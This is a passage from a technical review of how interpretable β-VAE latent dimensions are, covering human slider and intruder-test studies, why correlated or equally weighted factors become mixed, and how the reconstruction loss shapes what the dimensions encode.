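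On MNIST, none of the pairwise differences in questions solved met the significance threshold. The difference between the five-dimensional autoencoder and the semi-supervised model came closest, at p = 0.0006, and the same two models differed reliably in accumulated error. The β-TCVAE is the model most relevant to this report, and its advantage is less certain. Its published mean and standard deviation imply a p-value of roughly 0.015 against the autoencoder and 0.05 against the VAE. The threshold is strict, particularly because many of the 435 tests measure nearly the same thing, so these differences may well be real, but 15 people per model are too few to establish them.

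The study did not include a β-VAE with β above 1. On MNIST, people did barely better with the ordinary VAE (β = 1) than with the autoencoder. The β-TCVAE's result makes it plausible that a higher β would help people too. But a β-VAE penalises information more heavily than a β-TCVAE with the same β, so people could do worse with it if it blurs its pictures or loses factors.

The MNIST figures also leave out anyone who solved none of the seven questions. This filter removed people who had given up, along with some who never noticed the digit control. When Ross and colleagues raised the number of dimensions to ten, the filter kept 88% of participants for the semi-supervised model but only 42% for the autoencoder. The remaining participants solved 71% and 35% of the questions, respectively. If everyone excluded is counted as solving none, those figures fall to about 62% and 15%, so the filter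 probably makes the autoencoder look better than it was.

The two VAEs in the table have the same DCI disentanglement, 0.40, yet people rated one far harder than the other. The think-aloud sessions suggest why. On Sinelines, a participant quickly found one slider for slope and another for vertical position. On dSprites, another participant had to experiment more because two sliders moved the object diagonally. This resembles the earlier example of the white blob with its axes turned by 45 degrees. The dSprites participant could describe what the sliders did but still found them confusing to use, partly because the paths were also curved.

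### Guessing one dimension at a time

Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with a simpler one, in which people see a picture and guess whether its value on one dimension is low, medium or high. For help, they see either latent traversals or eight example pictures for each level. Random guessing gets about a third of the answers right.

No difference between the models on this task passed the significance threshold, and one of the largest was in the opposite direction from the one expected. On Sinelines with example pictures, people scored 0.81 on the autoencoder and 0.65 on the true factors (p = 0.003).

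The participants who thought aloud said they looked for the most similar picture, without working out what the dimension meant. The autoencoder's examples of low and high values sometimes varied so little within each group that matching was trivial. Matching could be hard for the true factors. A rotation near 0 degrees looks almost the same as one near 360, although one counts as low and the other as high, and a change of frequency is nearly invisible on a Sinelines curve with a very small amplitude. Accuracy was close to 100% for factors such as shape, scale and slope, but close to chance for rotation and phase, so a low score could come from the question rather than the dimension.

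The layout of the traversals also mattered. On dSprites, people answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, where the object moved in the same direction as the row of pictures.

People's confidence in their understanding did not distinguish the models. Participants who saw example pictures rated whether a Sinelines dimension made sense on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.73 for the autoencoder, 3.77 for the VAE and 3.73 for the true factors. Readers who feel that a dimension makes sense after seeing a row of pictures in a paper are in much the same position as these participants.

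### What people called the dimensions

In the MNIST think-aloud study, people could type a label next to each slider. Five participants used models with five dimensions, and the other five used models with ten. The table shows some of the labels.

| Model | Control | Labels from different people |
|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, 5 dimensions | Dimension 1 | thickness; 0-1; closedness; 2-0 |
| β-TCVAE, 5 dimensions | Dimension 5 | ccw (counterclockwise); 6-7; 7-6? |
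| β-TCVAE, 10 dimensions | Dimension 5 | makes things thick; thickness; thicker |
| β-TCVAE, 10 dimensions | Dimension 6 | x; ignore; nothing; nothing; no |
| Semi-supervised, 5 dimensions | Digit | number; Digit; Class; digit |
| Semi-supervised, 5 dimensions | Dimension 2 | ccw; LR Skew; Rotation; rotate; skew rotate cw/ccw |

Every participant could name at least one dimension of the β-TCVAE and of the semi-supervised model, but they mostly left the autoencoder's dimensions unnamed. They agreed most on the semi-supervised model, where they independently identified the digit and something like rotation, and less consistently on the β-TCVAE. A label such as "6-7" describes how the slider changed the digits that participant saw, and may not apply to a 4. Participants marked three of the ten-dimensional β-TCVAE's dimensions as doing nothing, which shows that collapsed dimensions are easy to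 recognise with a slider.

Ross and colleagues judged by eye which labels meant the same thing and gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. With at most five people per model, such a measure would be unstable anyway. "Thickness" and "rotation" are obvious guesses for any picture of a digit, and people also gave each of those labels to one autoencoder dimension. A stricter test would give one person's label to someone new and ask them to predict what the slider does.

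People who don't agree on a word for a dimension may still understand it. One participant could tell what some of the β-TCVAE's dimensions did but couldn't find a word for it. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their understanding of many of the dimensions at 3.6 for the five-dimensional semi-supervised model and 1.4 for the autoencoder. With ten dimensions, the semi-supervised model's rating fell to 2.4.

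### Understanding, or just an easier search?

People can solve the slider task without understanding the dimensions, by moving each slider in turn until the match percentage stops rising. Participants did this when they couldn't make sense of the autoencoder, and one said it left enough attention free to hold a conversation. If this blind search works better on some models than on others, the share of questions solved measures ease of search as well as understanding.

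Ross and colleagues consider a version of this objection. A model that reconstructs its data poorly can draw fewer distinct pictures, so a random search should hit the target sooner. The β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error on MNIST, 25.4 compared with the autoencoder's 15.5, and they accept that this may have helped people using it. But people did better with the semi-supervised model, which had a lower error of 20.8. On Sinelines, the true factors reproduce every curve exactly and still gave the best results.

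That answers the objection about size, but a search space can also be easy because of its shape. If the mismatch is the squared distance between the two pictures, and the sliders change the picture in orthogonal ways, then setting each slider once to its best value solves the question. If there are instead two sliders whose changes overlap with a cosine of 0.9, each pass after the first removes only 19% of the remaining slider error, and it takes 11 such passes to remove 90%. A VAE's diagonal noise pushes its decoder towards orthogonal changes, so people could do better with it than with an autoencoder just by watching the percentage. With the semi-supervised model, anyone can also read the digit off the target and select it, which removes much of the mismatch before they adjust the other sliders.

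Other observations are harder to explain by blind search. People improved most consistently from the early questions to the late ones on the true factors and the semi-supervised model, and sometimes got worse on the autoencoder. Participants who felt they understood a slider also said they knew in advance which way to move it. The slider task therefore seems to measure understanding to some extent, though the gaps in the table probably overstate the differences in understanding. A more direct test would be to calculate, from the recorded slider movements, the share of first moves that go towards the target, which would be about half under blind search.

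### More sliders, and more recent studies

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) removed the match percentage because Ross and colleagues' participants had sometimes relied on it alone. They asked 138 people to reconstruct faces from the image generator StyleGAN2, using one to ten sliders. The sliders controlled the main directions that principal component analysis found in the generator's internal code, so the study is more about how hard sliders are to use than about the quality of any learned axes.

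Each additional slider led to about 19% more slider movements and 27% more switches between sliders. It also multiplied the odds of a higher rating for "I could interpret which feature individual sliders represented" by 0.66, so going from one slider to five cuts those odds to about a fifth. The extra sliders controlled directions that account for less of the variation, which may explain part of this. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at a time. A β-VAE with ten dimensions exceeds that, but removing the collapsed ones may bring it within that limit.

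In half of the tasks, each slider had five preview pictures along it, in effect a small traversal of the current face. The previews reduced aimless trial and error, but Dang and colleagues found no significant improvement in speed, the accuracy of the reconstructed face, or how interpretable people thought the sliders were. Some participants who suggested improvements asked for text labels instead.

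Users of *LatentGandr* (2026), a tool for exploring the latent spaces of image generators, had similar complaints. In a questionnaire, they said it was somewhat unclear which visual features each slider controlled. Several found a slider harder to interpret when it changed more than one feature, and a few noticed that different sliders had overlapping effects. Disentanglement scores penalise both of these faults, which the users noticed without a list of generative factors.

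*From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) used a β-VAE's latent space as an interactive map on which 16 computer scientists could explore the behaviour of a separate image classifier. Compared with a static map, it helped them work out how an image would have to change for the classifier to assign it a different class, although the static map sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly. When the latent space has more than two dimensions, the map's axes are principal components, not latent dimensions, so the results don't show whether anybody understood any individual latent dimension.

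The Identikit Game, by Metta and colleagues, comes closer to the slider task. Players turn a starting image into a target image by moving through a β-VAE's latent space, with the two most relevant dimensions laid out as a grid of pictures. Recording success rates in such a game for models trained with several values of β and several seeds would fill the gap that Ross and colleagues left.

### Spotting the intruder

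Sliders need a decoder to turn an altered code back into a picture. Many models have only an encoder. Word embeddings, for example, represent each word by a list of numbers. For these models, researchers use the intruder test. They take the five items with the highest values on a dimension, add one item with a low value, shuffle the six, and ask people to pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds one time in six, so if people do much better, the five items have something recognizable in common.

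*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probable words. Most people will pick "apple" as the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". The intruder has to be improbable in the topic being tested but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out just because it is rare. Eight people answered each question, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder.

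The topic model that was generally best at predicting unseen documents did worst on this test. One possible reason is that it allows topics to be correlated, so an intruder from a related topic may fit in. People who missed the intruder weren't always choosing at random. In one political topic, seven of the eight people picked "taxis", one of the topic's own words.

Later studies applied the test to embedding dimensions, often with four top items instead of five, which raises the chance level to one in five. *SPINE* (2017), which trains sparse word embeddings, tested 300 of its 1,000 dimensions with online workers. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test* (2022), Musil and Mareček compared the original dimensions of word2vec, a standard embedding method, with the directions that independent component analysis finds in the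 same embeddings. They tested both ends of all 512 dimensions and also gave the test to language models.

| Judge | word2vec dimensions | Independent components |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4 (smaller test) | 27% | 51% |

The two sets of directions contain the same information, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of axes. The scores look low partly because most components have a clear meaning at only one end. On the word2vec dimensions, all three people picked the true intruder in 9% of the tests and the same wrong word in 12%, so agreement alone does not show that a dimension has a meaning.

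The language models' percentages are not directly comparable with the human ones. GPT-3.5 favoured words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and required at least three correct answers to count as a pass. A model that guessed independently each time would pass about 6% of these tests, compared with 20% for a person who guesses once.

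Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used the test on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many features, most of them zero at any given time. Judges saw five short texts, four that activate a feature and one intruder that does not, and had to pick the intruder. People were right 65% of the time, averaged over 56 features, compared with 20% by chance. These people were the researchers themselves, so outsiders might do worse. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was somewhat less accurate than people, but the features it scored well on were mostly the same ones (a rank correlation of 0.85). The choice of language model matters too, since a small Llama model scored only 27%.

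An intruder result also gives little detail about a dimension. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that it yields a yes-or-no verdict rather than a degree of interpretability. Averaging over many questions and judges gives more detail, as does taking items from different parts of the range. Paulo and Belrose drew each set of four texts from one tenth of a feature's active range, and accuracy was highest, at 78%, for texts from the top tenth. Testing the whole range matters even more for a β-VAE dimension than for a sparse feature, because a dimension that encodes size should be meaningful at every value.

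The intruder test doesn't require a label for the dimension, but it can be used to check one. In *Word Equations* (2020), people who saw the dimension's label as a hint found the intruder more often (p = 0.040). A useful label for a β-VAE dimension should also help people find the intruder when the test uses held-out images.

The intruder test does not detect every change of axes, although people's scores did differ between the word2vec dimensions and the independent components. If the axes of the code for the white blob were turned by 45 degrees, the five images with the highest u would all show a blob near the top right corner. An intruder from the bottom left would be obvious, so the dimension would pass even though it mixes horizontal and vertical position. A dimension that encodes which scanner took an image could pass just as easily if the scanners' images differ visibly in brightness.

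## When does one dimension mix several properties?

The best-documented cause of mixing is correlation between properties in the training data. β-VAE training also does little to separate two properties that change the image by equal amounts, and the model doesn't represent well properties whose values don't fit on a line, such as rotation through a full circle or a set of categories. Raising β seldom helps, and it can make the mixing worse when properties are correlated.

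### Why correlated properties become a sum and a difference

Foot length and height are correlated, although anyone can imagine a tall person with small feet. Let a be foot length and b be height, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that they change the picture by equal amounts and in orthogonal ways. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2

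Var(u) = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8

Var(v) = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2

Cov(u, v) = (Var(b) − Var(a))/2 = 0

So u and v are the principal components. Lucas and colleagues showed that a linear VAE with diagonal noise recovers the principal components exactly. The VAE's first dimension would therefore represent overall body size, and its second would represent height relative to foot length.

A large β removes the second dimension, v. With a decoder noise variance of 0.1, v collapses at β = 2 and u at β = 18, according to Wang and Ziyin's threshold. At β = 4 the code therefore holds only u, a single number for size. That number still explains 90% of the variance in foot length and 90% in height, so a probe would suggest that the code contains both. If foot length and height were unrelated in the population, it would explain only 50% of the variance in each.

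When two properties affect the picture unequally, only one of the two dimensions comes close to matching a single property. If foot length (a) changes the pixels three times as strongly as height (b) does, the first dimension becomes proportional to a + 0.09b, which is close enough to foot length. The second is proportional to b − 0.83a, which is roughly how much taller someone is than expected from their foot length. A user who labelled the second dimension "height" would misjudge the height of anyone with unusually large feet.

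Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If the prior treats the dimensions as independent but the factors are correlated, a model can match the data distribution exactly only if its code is entangled. A code with one dimension for each factor would make the decoder generate rare combinations of factor values too often. For two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, separating them lowers the log-probability by −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats, per image. If the factors were independent, separated and entangled codes could fit the data equally well, as Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows.

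### What happened in 4,260 models

Träuble and colleagues tested this by making pairs of factors correlated in standard datasets. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they sampled training images with probability proportional to

exp(−(c_1 − c_2)²/(2σ²))

A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For finely graded factors, their σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. They trained the six methods from Locatello and colleagues' study with six regularisation strengths and five seeds. This gave 180 models for each dataset and value of σ, or 2,880 in total, all trained without labels. They trained another 1,380 models with extra information.

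When object size and orientation were correlated in Shapes3D, models trained at σ = 0.2 and 0.4 typically encoded both factors in each of two dimensions. One dimension followed the line along which size and orientation increase together, and the other ran across it, so these nonlinear networks showed the sum-and-difference pattern. Traversals of the second dimension often stayed within combinations of size and orientation that were common in training.

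To measure how entangled two factors are, the researchers calculated how much each dimension mattered for predicting each factor, then deleted links between dimensions and factors that fell below a rising threshold. The pair's entanglement score reflects how high the threshold can go before shared dimensions no longer connect the two factors.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Typical other pair |
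|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and x position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on dSprites and MPI3D. This is likely because models separate the factors of dSprites and MPI3D less well to begin with, so there is less separation for correlation to reduce.

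The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend with correlation strength, partly because they average over all factors. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores for only the two correlated factors, DCI showed the mixing, while the other scores showed weak trends or none. Anyone who suspects that two particular factors are mixed should therefore score that pair separately.

Without labels, a lack of correlation between dimensions suggests mixing if the properties are known to be correlated. For example, if height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8 in the data, a code that separates them must have two correlated dimensions, but the mixed dimensions u and v are uncorrelated. Finding correlated dimensions is weaker evidence that a code separates the properties, since Locatello and colleagues found correlated mean codes even on data with independent factors.

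A more direct check is to compare people of the same height whose feet differ in length. If a dimension represents only height, its value should hardly change among them. This check needs labels for height and foot length, and enough people with unusual proportions.

### Repairing the axes

The models that mixed properties still encoded them in an orderly way, which makes it possible to repair the mixing after training. One model correctly reconstructed combinations of size and orientation that had almost no chance of appearing in training, and its codes for them extended the grid formed by the codes for the training images.

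Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two dimensions that mattered most for the correlated factors. They then fitted a linear regression from those dimensions to the factors and replaced the dimensions with the regression's predictions. On Shapes3D at σ = 0.2, 100 labels cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels cut it only to 0.15, still above the 0.07 of a typical other pair of factors. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels cut it from 0.26 to 0.10.

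This takes little effort, but it fixes only the pairs that someone has labeled. It also needs both dimensions to be active. If β is so high that v has collapsed, no regression can separate foot length from height using u alone. For correlated properties, a lower β is therefore safer, even though it leaves the axes mixed.

Training on pairs of images worked even better. The researchers trained 360 β-VAEs on pairs that differed in one factor, without labelling which one, and many reached a perfect DCI score. The pairs followed the same correlation, so training did not require unusual combinations of factors, though someone had to know that only one factor differed in each pair.

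### Methods designed for correlated factors

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaces independence with the weaker requirement that every combination of two dimensions' values should be possible, even if some are rare. Its penalty, HFS, takes two dimensions at a time, forms every combination of their values in a training batch, and finds the combination farthest from any real code in the batch.

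Suppose a and b each run from −1 to 1 and every combination occurs. The codes (a, b) fill a square, so the penalty is zero. The codes (u, v) fill a diamond, since someone with the largest possible u must have v = 0. The point where u and v are both at their maximum, (√2, √2), is a distance of 1 from the nearest actual code. The penalty is therefore lower when the codes keep a and b separate, however strongly the two are correlated.

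The table gives median DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D, for models trained on correlated images and tested on uncorrelated ones.

| Correlation in training | β-VAE | β-VAE with HFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| One pair of factors | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| One factor with all the others | 0.38 | 0.64 |

HFS improves the score in every row, but by about as much without correlation as with it, so part of the benefit is unrelated to correlated factors. With three correlated pairs, the score is still poor. These pairs used σ = 0.1, a correlation of about 0.94, which makes the most mismatched combination e^50 times less likely than a matched one. No dataset would contain that combination, so the requirement that every combination be possible is met only in theory. On dSprites, a single correlated pair cut the β-VAE's score from 0.32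 to 0.10, and HFS raised it only to 0.20.

The same study provides the most direct evidence about β. Raising β lowered disentanglement on correlated versions of Shapes3D. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the pressure for latent dimensions to be independent.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) avoids that pressure by rewarding codes that still give valid pictures when their parts are exchanged between images. On Shapes3D, its DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and between 0.80 and 0.81 with one, two or three correlated pairs. These scores vary much less than those in the table, but they come from three seeds. The designer also has to specify in advance how parts may be exchanged, which is an assumption about the factors.

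If labels are available during training, independence can be required only among examples with the same label value. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) proposes that two parts of the code should share no information once the value of one labelled attribute is known. In the example, the code for foot length may be informative about height overall, but among people of the same height it should share no information with the other dimension.

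*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models the dependence between factors by assuming that each is a function of its causes plus independent noise. For example, a pendulum's angle and a lamp's position determine the pendulum's shadow. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on simulated physics, but also proves that the assumption does not rule out mixing. An encoder can store one factor and, for a second factor, store only the part that the first does not explain. The two stored numbers are then independent and satisfy the assumption, but the second again measures how far a property differs from what the first predicts.

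Simon and colleagues tested their penalised flows on artificial data built to meet the method's assumptions. When the flows could learn a dependent prior, they recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones. A standard β-VAE uses an independent prior regardless of the data.

### Properties that matter equally

Mixing can also occur when the factors are independent. If two factors change the picture in orthogonal ways and by the same amount, their columns in the decoder's Jacobian stay orthogonal and equal in length after any rotation. The encoder's noise then damages the reconstruction equally at every angle, so the mechanism that normally determines the axes cannot do so. Allen's identifiability proof for linear VAEs excludes this case by assuming distinct singular values, so no two directions have equal effects.

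Rolínek and colleagues deliberately produced this mixing in linear β-VAEs. They mapped a square of points linearly into three dimensions, trained the models on the result, and varied how much more the map stretched one factor than the other. When it stretched both equally, four restarts gave four arbitrary rotations. The last column below uses the earlier calculation to give the penalty for turning the axes by 45 degrees, which is ln((1 + r²)/(2r)) nats, where r is the ratio of the two stretches.

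| Stretch of one factor | Disentanglement score (mean ± standard deviation) | KL cost of a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 0.017 nats |
| 1.5 | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 0.080 nats |

In this simple setting, a small difference in effect is enough to fix the axes. A higher β increases a small penalty for rotating them, but when the effects are exactly equal, the penalty is zero at every β.

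Putting extra weight on total correlation, as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE do, might work where β fails. *σ-PCA* (2023) explains that variance cannot identify a rotation when the components have equal variances, but independence can if they are not Gaussian. Rolínek and colleagues' square is not Gaussian, so the extra weight would favour the right axes.

Horizontal and vertical position are the obvious candidates for mixing, since moving a shape sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it upwards. This may be why a participant in Ross and colleagues' study found two sliders that moved the object diagonally.

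Retraining the model several times can help show whether dimensions mix two properties because the properties are equally important or because they are correlated. Dimensions tend to encode the same sum and difference of correlated properties in every run, but they mix equally important properties at a different angle each time. In the equally important case, two dimensions from one run will jointly predict two from another almost perfectly, although no single dimension has a close match. The two dimensions should also have similar average KL terms.

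### A faint pattern can turn the axes

Restarts of the same β-VAE on the same data can give either separated or mixed axes, which suggests that several sets of axes have nearly equal losses. Zietlow and colleagues exploited this to change which set wins, without changing the generative factors:

1. They trained a β-VAE many times on the original images and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG, one disentangled and one entangled.
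2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image. The pattern depended on the image's factor values, and made the image easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder from the disentangled one.
3. They trained new models on the altered images, and on a control set with random noise of the same maximum strength.

The pattern could change a pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D. The table shows the mean MIG over ten seeds.

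| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the pattern lowered the β-VAE's score almost to that of a plain autoencoder (0.06), while the noise did no harm. On dSprites, noise alone accounts for more than half of the β-VAE's drop, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the pattern did. PCL, the only non-VAE method, was unaffected, but it also uses the order of images in a sequence. That extra information does not fully explain the result, since SlowVAE, a VAE that also uses sequences, still fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on Shapes3D.

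Retuning β did not fully restore the models' scores. They recovered somewhat at much higher values of β, but only once the network had fewer active dimensions than there were factors. Zietlow and colleagues excluded those runs because the models could not represent every factor.

They conclude that β-VAEs succeed on the standard datasets because the factors happen to line up with the main directions of pixel variation. One objection is that the altered images contain a new visible feature. The network that drew the pattern first compressed all the factors into a single number, so the pattern depends on a mixture of them, and a model that encodes it is not making an obvious mistake. But this objection supports the practical point that a β-VAE follows what varies in the pixels, and that a feature too faint for a person to care about can determine what its dimensions mean.

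A user is unlikely to spot such a pattern by looking at the images. A reasonable test would be to retrain on slightly blurred or recoloured copies and check whether the same dimensions reappear. If they do not, their alignment depended on fine details of the pixels.

### Circles and categories

Some properties do not fit on one latent dimension at all. Suppose an encoder assigns each angle θ a single number f(θ) that changes smoothly, and compare each angle with its opposite:

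g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°)

When one dimension encodes an object's rotation, g is the difference between the numbers it gives the object and the same object facing the other way. After half a turn, g has the same size but the opposite sign, so it must pass through zero on the way. At that point, the two opposite orientations get the same number. The only way to avoid this is a jump, where two nearly identical pictures get very different numbers. With two dimensions, the angles can be placed on a circle, which avoids the problem.

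Mixing several factors in one dimension is different from splitting one factor across several dimensions. In the DCI scores, low disentanglement indicates mixing, and high disentanglement with low completeness indicates splitting.

In the β-VAEs with the lowest MIG on the original Shapes3D, Zietlow and colleagues found that two dimensions shared wall hue and orientation in a consistent way. In the plane formed by these dimensions, hue was the angle around the centre and orientation was the distance from it. Moving along either dimension therefore changes both hue and orientation, except at points on the axes. Different runs mixed the factors in much the same way, which is a reason for caution with methods such as UDR that treat agreement between runs as evidence of disentanglement.

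The runs with the highest MIG encoded hue in its own dimension, and traversals of that dimension started at green and ended at cyan. These hues are neighbours, which suggests that the networks cut the hue circle between them and laid it out as a line. The dimension is easy to name, but two walls with similar hues on either side of the cut get values at opposite ends.

Categories raise a related difficulty because they have no natural order. A single dimension has to put a square, an ellipse and a heart in some order, which makes the middle shape look intermediate between the other two. If the three pictures are equally different from one another, they form a triangle, which needs two dimensions. In general, k equally different categories need k − 1 dimensions. If the categories are also equally common, their variance is the same in every direction of that space, so a linear β-VAE has no preferred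 axes within it, and each dimension would respond only to shape but have no simple name.

Correlated factors are also harder to separate when one is categorical. In Träuble and colleagues' experiments, linear regression failed when one of the factors was object colour, whose values have no linear order. A small neural network using 1,000 labels reduced the entanglement score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and orientation.

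The simplest way to notice these cases is to plot two dimensions against each other. A ring suggests a circular factor, and separate clumps suggest categories. Colouring the points by a second property shows whether the same two dimensions also encode that property. A grid of decoded images that varies both dimensions is more informative than a separate traversal of each.

Raising β can fix the kind of splitting that Burgess and colleagues saw with the white blob, but it cannot fit an angle, whose values form a circle, onto a single dimension. In the linear model, the sine and cosine of an evenly spread angle have equal variance if they change the picture equally, so both remain as β rises until they disappear together.

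## What do the dimensions encode in real data?

In real data, the latent dimensions of a β-VAE tend to encode whatever changes the most pixels, which is often nuisance variation such as the lighting, the angle of a cell, or the scanner. The clearest successes come from datasets that researchers had cleaned and aligned beforehand. Researchers also named many of the published dimensions by looking at traversals, without taking measurements to confirm the names.

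### Why a lesion loses to a change of brightness

The reconstruction term adds up pixel errors regardless of what the pixels show. Suppose a 64×64 scan is 0.1 brighter than usual, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the decoder's output leaves out this change, each of the 4,096 pixels is off by 0.1, for a squared error of 4,096 × 0.1², or about 41. If the output leaves out a 5×5 lesion that differs from the surrounding tissue by 0.8, the squared error is 25 × 0.8², or 16. Encoding the brightness therefore reduces the error more than twice as much as encoding the lesion, even though the lesion is what a doctor cares about.

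The gap widens if lesions are rare. If brightness varies between scans with a standard deviation of 0.1, its variance in pixel space is 41. A lesion that appears in a fraction p of scans has a variance of 16p(1 − p), which is 4 if half the scans have one and 0.76 if one in twenty does. In the linear model with a decoder noise variance of 1, the brightness dimension collapses at β = 41 and the common lesion's dimension at β = 4. The rare lesion has no dimension even at β = 1.

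Cropping the image helps, but raising its resolution doesn't, because that multiplies both errors by the same amount. In a 16×16 crop around the lesion, ignoring the brightness adds only 2.6 to the error, while ignoring the lesion still adds 16. Another option is to weight the errors. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* (2025) trains a β-VAE with 32 dimensions on heartbeat recordings and gives a weight of 10 to the QRS complex, the brief spike when the heart's main chambers contract. Both fixes require knowing in advance where the important part is.

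The arithmetic also shows that selecting dimensions by their variance can mislead. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI*, by Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo, presents an interface for medical images that prioritizes high-variance dimensions, on the grounds that these tend to be more meaningful. In the example above, this rule would select the brightness and might hide the lesion.

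### Changing the reconstruction loss

*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) uses the reconstruction loss to measure how far apart two images in a dataset are. The encoder adds noise, so the decoder sometimes receives a code that belongs to a different image and reconstructs that one instead. This mistake adds least to the loss when the two images are close by this measure, so training puts such images near each other in the latent space.

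To find out which factors matter most to the loss, they averaged the distance between images that differ in only one factor. On dSprites this gives position, then scale, shape and orientation, the same order in which Burgess and colleagues' experiment admitted them. On SmallNORB, a set of toy photographs, lighting comes first by a wide margin:

| What differs between the two photographs | Average distance |
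|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.053 |
| Category of toy | 0.011 |
| Rotation | 0.009 |
| Individual toy within the category | 0.007 |
| Camera elevation | 0.003 |
| Everything (two random photographs) | 0.054 |

Changing only the lighting alters a photograph almost as much as replacing it with a random one. A model with little capacity will therefore encode the lighting before it encodes what the toy is.

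Michlo and colleagues then built a dataset, XYSquares, to make the pixel loss fail. Each image shows a red, a green and a blue square, each 8×8 pixels, on a 64×64 canvas. The squares move in steps of 8 pixels, and the six factors are their horizontal and vertical positions, which are obvious to a person. But a square's old and new positions never overlap, so moving it changes 128 of the image's 12,288 colour values, whether it goes to the next cell or across the canvas. The pixel distance is 0.0104 in both cases, so the model cannot learn the order of the positions from the loss.

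Both a β-VAE and Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs of images that share some factors, scored far worse on XYSquares than on four standard datasets, even with the best of the eight β values and two code sizes tried. The scores rose when Michlo and colleagues shortened the squares' steps so that neighbouring positions overlapped.

They also raised the scores by changing the loss instead of the images. They blurred the original and the reconstruction with a window 63 pixels wide, computed the squared error between the blurred versions, and added it to the usual loss with a weight of 63². Blurred squares overlap more when they are closer together, so the new loss does order the positions by distance. Over five runs per setting, both models separated the factors much better with the new loss.

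From this they conclude that disentanglement in VAEs is largely accidental and that the usual focus on the KL term is misplaced. The second conclusion goes too far, because in Rolínek and colleagues' control experiment the alignment disappeared once the encoder's noise could be correlated, even though the reconstruction loss stayed the same. A better reading is that the noise aligns the axes, while the loss determines which changes in the image count as large. The blur also worked because the experimenters knew that the factors were positions. They acknowledge that adjusting the loss to suit the task is a form of supervision.

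### Faces matched to neurons in macaques

The strongest scientific result for β-VAE comes from comparing its dimensions with single brain cells. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of two macaques' brains, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The researchers trained 400 β-VAEs, each with 50 latent dimensions, on mirror images of nearly the same photographs, using ten seeds for each of 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20. They kept the 51 models with the best scores on UDR, which measures agreement between runs.

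The researchers used lasso regression to predict each neuron's firing rate from the latent dimensions. The alignment score is high when one dimension accounts for most of the prediction. β-VAE scored higher than an ordinary VAE, principal and independent component analysis, two face classifiers and a partly hand-built model of faces. The score fell sharply when the researchers replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, which shows that the match depends on the axes and not only on the information in the code. Across all 400 models, alignment and UDR had a correlation of 0.96.

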